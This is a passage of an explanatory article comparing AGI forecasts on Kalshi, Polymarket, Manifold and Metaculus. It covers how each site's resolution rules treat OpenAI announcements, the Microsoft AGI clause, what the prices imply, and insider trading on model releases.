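Brockman's remarks would probably have satisfied the Manifold wording if he had made them a year earlier. The rule names him, and "I do think we're there" is a claim on most readings. A trader who correctly predicted what OpenAI's president would tell reporters could therefore have had a good argument for a payout in Manifold's play money, mana, but not in the real-money market.

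### What Altman has said

In August 2026 Altman said that by the end of the year OpenAI would have an internal system that he would call AGI. This was a prediction, so it couldn't trigger a payout under any of the three rules. If Altman said in December that the system now existed and was AGI, Polymarket's contract should resolve Yes, because he would be speaking as chief executive about something OpenAI had built. None of the rules requires the company to release the system. Kalshi's longer rule would probably be satisfied too, provided he said that OpenAI had developed AGI and not merely that he would call the system AGI.

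If the system existed and Altman kept quiet, his prediction would be right and Yes would still lose.

On the *Sources* podcast, before Brockman's briefing, he called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", said it was "sort of" here or at least close, and didn't think declaring it would have any significance. These remarks could move the price either way, because an executive who considers the word meaningless has no reason to announce AGI formally but also has less reason to be careful about using the word in an interview.

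### What the prices did

Polymarket's contract for 2026 rose from about 12.5¢ to 14¢ in the week to 18 May. By early June it was at 12¢, with total trading of about $78,000. These prices were within the 11% to 15% range that The Information found at Polymarket and Kalshi in late 2025.

A contract with a fixed deadline should normally lose value as time runs out, but those prices barely changed. If traders began the year at 13% and thought an announcement equally likely in every month, the price should have fallen to about 8¢ by 18 May. The actual price of 14¢ implied that an announcement had become about 1.7 times as likely per month. Traders may have raised their estimates because models improved. The cost of tying up money until December may also explain part of the gap.

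It is unclear how prices moved after the September briefing, or whether either site settled a contract based on it, clarified its rules or faced a dispute. The arguments above are about how the rules should apply, not what Kalshi or UMA's voters did.

### A forecast of publicity and legal advice?

Critics can object that a contract like this measures what is convenient for OpenAI to say. The best evidence for this is OpenAI's agreement with its largest backer, Microsoft, under which declaring AGI once had legal consequences.

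The agreement originally licensed only OpenAI's pre-AGI technology to Microsoft, and OpenAI's board decided when the company had attained AGI. A declaration could therefore have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's best models. The two companies had also reportedly tied AGI to about $100 billion in profits. A commenter on the Manifold market argued that OpenAI couldn't declare AGI until it reached that figure, so an announcement was probably years away. Another replied that OpenAI only had to claim AGI for the market to resolve Yes. The second commenter was right about the rules, but the contract still gave OpenAI good reason to keep its executives from speaking loosely about AGI, as the first commenter's argument suggested.

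The companies revised the agreement in October 2025. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including models built after AGI. Some of the payments between the companies still depended on the panel's finding. In April 2026 they dropped the AGI provision. *Impact of the AGI Agreement Termination on Microsoft and OpenAI* (Miller, 2026) discusses this change. The dropped provision was the missing trigger Brockman mentioned in September.

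So the same remark could have started a very expensive dispute in 2024, but was only a closing remark in 2026. The chance of an announcement depended partly on negotiations unrelated to the models' capabilities. It isn't obvious whether the change should have raised or lowered the price, because it removed a reason for OpenAI to avoid declaring AGI along with the main practical reason to declare it formally.

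OpenAI also has a financial motive to say it has reached AGI. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, agreed with Altman that AGI was a marketing term, but told Information Age that OpenAI needs to "achieve" it to keep raising funds. The company was worth more than $852 billion and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Siegler also thought Brockman was using the word for marketing and had nothing to lose by it. A share sale could also make OpenAI more careful, because companies can face lawsuits over misleading statements to investors, and "Welcome to the AGI era" is much easier to defend in court than "we have built AGI".

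OpenAI can choose how it describes a model and which results it publishes. TechRepublic noted that the Astra launch materials left out results on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of economically valuable work, although the charter defines AGI in terms of such work. A formal announcement of AGI would have triggered payment to Yes holders even without those results.

A few people at OpenAI can also decide the outcome by adding or deleting a sentence in a blog post. Kalshi bars anyone with material non-public information from trading its any-company contract. If the ban works, the remaining traders are guessing at a decision that others may already have made.

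### Is the announcement worth forecasting anyway?

Defenders of these contracts can accept most of this and reply that an announcement is an event in its own right. If OpenAI formally declared AGI, governments and OpenAI's investors, customers and competitors would have to decide how to respond, whether or not they believed it. Someone thinking of buying OpenAI's shares would want to know the chance that a declaration comes before the sale. A contract on whether AGI "really" exists would be less useful for that purpose, even if someone could write one.

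The announcement also depends partly on the technology, because a premature claim invites ridicule. Walsh confidently predicted that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. The ARC Prize Foundation, on whose ARC-AGI-3 test Astra had scored 99.9% with a specially adapted setup, said it was not claiming the model was AGI. OpenAI would have found it far harder to make the same claim about a much weaker model. In the equation above, P(*A* | *G*) is probably higher than P(*A* | not *G*), so a rising price should count as some evidence that AGI is closer, provided nothing else has changed OpenAI's reasons for making the announcement.

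How much an announcement would change is less certain. Altman thinks it wouldn't matter. Siegler complained that every headline would be Brockman's closing line and that nothing would change overnight. If they are right, the contract is useful mainly to people who trade on headlines, such as short-term investors in AI companies, and much less useful to someone trying to work out when AI will be able to do their job.

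## How do the prices compare with Metaculus and Manifold, and which should be believed?

Metaculus has two long-running questions about AGI, and both can resolve without anyone calling a system AGI. Users forecast when a single AI system will be able to pass four tests.

*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) has easier tests. The system has to pass a Turing test, in which judges hold typed conversations and try to tell the machine from a person. It also has to score 90% on a test of what ambiguous pronouns refer to, match the 75th percentile of students in SAT mathematics, and explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

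The general AI question is much harder. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a play-money copy, lists its tests:

- a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges are trying to unmask the machine
- assembling a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from ordinary instructions, given suitable robot hardware
- 90% on average in a large set of exam questions across many subjects
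- 90% of interview-level problems in a coding benchmark called APPS, on the first attempt

Manifold's copy is supposed to use the same criteria as Metaculus, but it also requires at least 75% in every exam subject. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* shows that this condition was no longer on Metaculus's own page by February 2026.

The general question can resolve without anyone running the tests, because Metaculus would also accept a "confident credible statement" from the developers that their system could pass, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts he chooses. A company's statement could therefore settle this question too, though the company would have to claim something far more specific than AGI. The answer is the date the public first learned of the system's capabilities, so Metaculus could decide in 2028 that the right answer was 2026.

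AI systems have come close to passing most of these tests. Blockchain News reported that Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, argued in February 2026 that only the Atari game remained on the weak question's list. Leading models already average above 90% on the exam questions in the general question. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, though a trader on Manifold's *AGI When?* pointed out that the conversations lasted only five minutes. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competition programming problems, reached 53% by the end of 2025. Competition problems are mostly harder than interview problems, so the APPS test is probably within reach. The model car is the most likely of the remaining tests to hold AI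 systems back.

Both questions were still open in the second half of 2026, when Metaculus showed a median of 3 September 2027 for the weak question. The median had been 17 October 2027 in October 2025, so it moved only about six weeks earlier during months of rapid AI progress. That makes sense if the remaining uncertainty is mostly about whether someone will test a model on an old video game under the right conditions.

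### Markets that depend on someone's judgement

Manifold lets users create markets and decide the outcomes. Its market *Will AI achieve AGI (Artificial General Intelligence) by 2030?* resolves Yes only if a system performs at expert level in at least five fields, picks up new tasks with little instruction and does useful work over several days. The system must also either be widely recognized as AGI or meet the definition in OpenAI's charter. The creator says "marketing claims alone" won't suffice without outside verification. If OpenAI formally declared AGI and independent researchers disagreed, Polymarket's contract could pay Yes while this market stayed open.

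The creator will cancel the market and refund everyone if the answer is "genuinely ambiguous" at the deadline. This changes what the price means. Write *y* for the chance of Yes and *c* for the chance of cancellation. A trader who pays *p* for a share expects to get back *y* + *cp*, so the break-even price is

*p* = *y* / (1 − *c*)

In May 2026 the price was 50%. A trader who gave an ambiguous ending a 30% chance and a Yes only 35% could still accept that price. The market also had only about ten traders, so it was little more than a small poll.

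A more active Manifold series covers AGI year by year and defines it as the ability to learn, reason and solve problems much as a human does. Its market *Will we get AGI before 2027?* had 309 traders in May. The series' creator has since deleted their account, so the site's moderators now have to interpret the definition.

In the comments on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, a moderator suggested using a strict Turing test or the standard of a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that could take over a remote employee's job. Some traders objected that the original definition requires learning quickly from experience, and that a machine could do such a job without this ability. The moderator disclosed betting heavily on No. UMA voters can have a similar conflict of interest, but this one was at least public and involved play money.

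The moderators later tied the series to another Manifold market on the year AGI arrives. If that market shows no AGI by a given year, the corresponding contract in the series resolves No, but a Yes only leads to a closer review. Traders therefore have good reason to price in some reluctance to declare AGI. One trader suggested that the price had fallen earlier because people realised the moderators would be more conservative than the creator.

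*AGI When?* is the largest of these markets, with about 1,100 traders, and probably the least useful. It resolves to the year in which an AI can pass a demanding Turing test. The expected date was once 2031, according to an old comment, but by May 2026 it was 2046, even though models had improved enormously. Traders in the comments doubted that anyone would organise the test or train a model to lie well enough to pass it.

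The date is also a mean, so a small chance of a very late arrival can push it back by years. When the market showed 2031, one trader added up the probabilities and found a 62% chance of arrival before 2030.

### The forecasts side by side

In the table, Kalshi's prices come from Solflare's listings, Polymarket's from Orrery, and the Manifold figure for late 2025 from The Information. The Manifold series also includes *Will we get AGI before 2028?* and *Will we get AGI before 2029?*.

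| Site and event | Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi: OpenAI announces AGI | April 2026 | 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028, 44% before 2030 |
| Polymarket: OpenAI announces AGI | May 2026 | 14% before 2027 |
| Kalshi: any company announces AGI | June 2026 | 64% before 2029, 71% before 2030, 73% before 2031 |
| Metaculus: general AI system | October 2025 | Median June 2033 |
| Metaculus: general AI system | February 2026 | Median April 2033 |
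| Metaculus: general AI system | Second half of 2026 | Median November 2030 |
| Metaculus: weakly general AI system | Second half of 2026 | Median September 2027 |
| Manifold: AGI, moderators decide | April–May 2026 | 3% before 2027, 15% before 2028, 29% before 2029 |
| Manifold: AGI, creator decides | May 2026 | 50% before 2030 |
| Manifold: AGI | Late 2025 | Even odds of before or after 2036 |

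Kalshi's April prices imply an 11% chance that OpenAI first announces AGI in 2027. But that possibility only arises if OpenAI hasn't announced it by the end of 2026, which had an 85% chance. Given no earlier announcement, the chance for 2027 is therefore

(26 − 15) / (100 − 15) = 11/85 ≈ 13%

and for 2028 and 2029 together it is

(44 − 26) / (100 − 26) = 18/74 ≈ 24%

Spread evenly over two years, 24% is also about 13% a year. So the prices imply almost the same chance of an announcement in 2027, 2028 and 2029, which is odd if traders think an announcement depends mainly on AI getting better. They may think that a company that hasn't announced AGI by 2028 has lost interest in using the word. The cost of tying up money also makes the later prices less reliable as probabilities, so the match could be a coincidence.

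The any-company prices look stranger. They imply a 19% chance of a first announcement in 2029 if none has come earlier, but only a 7% chance in 2030 on the same condition. There is no obvious reason for such a drop, so it seems more likely to come from thin trading than from traders' beliefs about 2030.

### Why 44% doesn't contradict a later date for AGI

A 44% chance of an announcement before 2030 puts the median announcement date after 2029. If the rate of 13% a year continued, the chance would pass 50% in late 2030. In February, Metaculus's median date for a general AI system was April 2033, about two and a half years later.

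A gap of that size is reasonable because OpenAI can announce AGI without a robot that builds model cars, and before independent researchers accept the claim. Either event could happen without the other, so a trader can't combine bets on the two for a guaranteed profit. By contrast, an OpenAI announcement would normally satisfy Kalshi's any-company rule too. If the OpenAI contract cost more than the any-company contract for the same deadline, a trader could profit from the difference.

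Metaculus's February median was out of line with the Kalshi price, but later Metaculus forecasts had nearly closed the gap by the second half of 2026. Metaculus then showed a 25% chance of a general AI system by March 2028 and 50% by November 2030. A straight line between those points gives about 42% before 2030, close to Kalshi's 44% from months earlier.

The forecasts for 2026 differ much more. In May, the chance that OpenAI would announce AGI by the end of the year was 14% on Polymarket, while the chance that anyone would create it was 3% on Manifold. Both figures can be right only if there was at least about an 11% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI when no one had created a system that Manifold's moderators would recognise as AGI.

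Part of the difference may also come from how each site's users estimate the odds of unlikely events. In October 2025, Metaculus users gave a 1% chance that a major lab would claim AGI in 2025. With about two months left, that works out to roughly 6% a year for all the major labs. In late 2025, prices on Kalshi and Polymarket implied an 11% to 15% chance of an announcement by OpenAI alone in 2026. People may have expected 2026 to be more eventful, but traders on the betting sites also have less reason to correct a price that is too high, because doing so ties up their money.

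### Does real money make forecasts better?

The two real-money sites had similar prices on the closest match in the table, 15% at Kalshi in April and 14% at Polymarket in May. Gebele and Matthes found a larger average gap, 2–4%, between equivalent contracts. They also found that only about 6% of events had contracts on more than one site at the same time, and that some apparent matches weren't the same bet. For instance, Kalshi's contract on New York's highest temperature uses a weather station in Central Park, while Polymarket's uses one at LaGuardia Airport.

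Differences in the rules can produce much larger gaps. Before the 2026 US midterms, a Manifold market gave a 59% chance that observers would consider the elections free and fair, while a similar Metaculus question gave 92%. Astral Codex Ten noted that the Metaculus question could resolve Yes even if observers reported isolated problems, while the Manifold market depended on the opinions of observers and news media, who can usually find something to criticise. "AGI" is at least as vague as "free and fair", so a 30-point gap between AGI forecasts may not reflect any disagreement about AI.

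Research on whether real money makes prediction markets more accurate is mostly old and about other subjects. *Prediction Markets: Does Money Matter?* (Servan-Schreiber et al., 2004) compared a real-money site with a play-money site on 208 American football games and found no significant difference in accuracy. *Statistical Tests of Real-Money versus Play-Money Prediction Markets* (Rosenbloom and Notz, 2006) found the real-money site more accurate on subjects other than sport, which somewhat favours Kalshi and Polymarket. But a football bettor learns the result within a week, whereas someone betting on AGI before 2030 may wait years to be paid. It's doubtful that the advantage survives such a wait in a market with little money in it.

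### How good have AI forecasts been?

Todd's article, from October 2026, is the most relevant evidence on AI forecasts in general, though he scores people and panels rather than prediction markets. He found that over the previous 18 months almost everyone had underestimated how fast AI would progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated it most. AI experts did better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and someone who assumed that their six-month predictions would take six to 18 months to come true would have done well.

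Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted in 2025 that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, would be 32% by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would take until about 2054 to solve an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the prize problems.

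This suggests that Metaculus's dates may be too late, since its users are the kind of people who made these mistakes. But the misses Todd lists aren't independent. If progress in general is faster than people expect, they will be wrong about mathematics, coding and revenue all at once, which is closer to one large error than a dozen small ones. Faster progress in mathematics also did little for robots that assemble model cars, and it didn't help anyone predict what OpenAI's lawyers would let the company say. Forecasters were also right to expect no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

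The sites' forecasts have also been unstable. *Forecasting AGI*, an Alignment Forum post, reported a Metaculus median of mid-2030 in early 2025. The median had moved to June 2033 by October and was back to November 2030 in the second half of 2026. A three-year shift that mostly reversed suggests the forecasters had little firm evidence to begin with.

AI systems may soon offer a better alternative. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says they now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, though researchers don't yet know how well they do on less traditional ones. Alexander complains that prediction markets and Metaculus cover few questions and that their resolution criteria constantly trip people up. An AI forecaster can answer any question its user writes, but a question about AGI must still define the term.

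### Insider trading on model releases

A model's release date is one of the few things in these markets that some people know in advance. The Information reported that companies were trying to stop employees from betting on such knowledge. OpenAI later dismissed an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, WIRED reported in February 2026. Kalshi bans insiders from its any-company contract and has punished traders in other markets, including a video editor for the YouTuber MrBeast. Enforcement is harder at Polymarket, where anyone can see the trades on the blockchain but not necessarily who made them.

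Some economists defend insider trading in prediction markets, arguing that the purpose of prices is to inform people. An engineer who knows that a model will come out on Thursday can bet on it and move the price, which gives everyone else information the company would keep private. Critics usually reply that other traders will leave if they keep losing to people who already know the answer.

Glosten and Milgrom's standard model of trading shows how both effects arise. Suppose a release contract is at 50¢ and 10% of orders come from insiders, who always buy the winning side. The other 90% are split evenly between Yes and No. Then 55% of orders will be for Yes if the release is coming, and 45% if it isn't. An order for Yes therefore raises the estimated chance of a release from 50% to 55%.

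Anyone selling Yes for less than 55¢ or buying it for more than 45¢ would lose money on average, so the spread has to be at least 10¢. Each trade moves the price towards the truth, but an outsider now pays 5¢ a share more than the contract seemed to be worth. If outsiders leave, insiders place a larger share of the orders and the spread widens, reaching 30¢ when insiders place 30% of them.

Whether this matters depends on why the outsiders are trading. In a post quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, divides the people who lose money in these markets into naive traders, people who pay to attract information, and people buying insurance against an event. A company that subsidised a market to learn when a rival would release its next model would want the rival's engineers to trade, but a start-up insuring itself against the same release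 would lose money to them and gain nothing from it.

Any gain in accuracy from inside information probably comes mostly in the final days before a release, and an employee with a large bet on No has a reason to delay the release. Inside information doesn't help much with AGI by 2030, because the decision it would concern hasn't been made yet.

### No track record on AGI

Few AGI contracts have resolved, and those that have mostly resolved No. Manifold's *Will OpenAI say GPT-5 is AGI?* resolved No in August 2025, and Metaculus' *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* did the same after the year ended. Polymarket's 2025 contract also appears to have resolved No. These are far too few resolutions to measure calibration, which is whether events priced at 14% happen about 14% of the time.

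If 14¢ were the right price for each contract, 20 independent contracts would all have to resolve No before the chance of such a run fell below 5%. The contracts may not be independent, because one OpenAI announcement could settle contracts at Kalshi, Polymarket and Manifold on the same day. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting.

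The definition of the milestone also matters. In one survey, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while their median for the full automation of labour was 2116. A difference in accuracy between Kalshi and Metaculus could not plausibly produce a 69-year gap, so readers should decide which question they want answered before choosing a site.

Kalshi and Polymarket are the better guides to whether OpenAI will announce AGI, though their near-term prices are probably a little high. Metaculus's general question is more useful for predicting what AI will be able to do, because it has fixed tests and about 1,900 forecasters. One of its four tests involves robots, and readers who don't care about that one should expect AI to pass the other three well before the question's median date.
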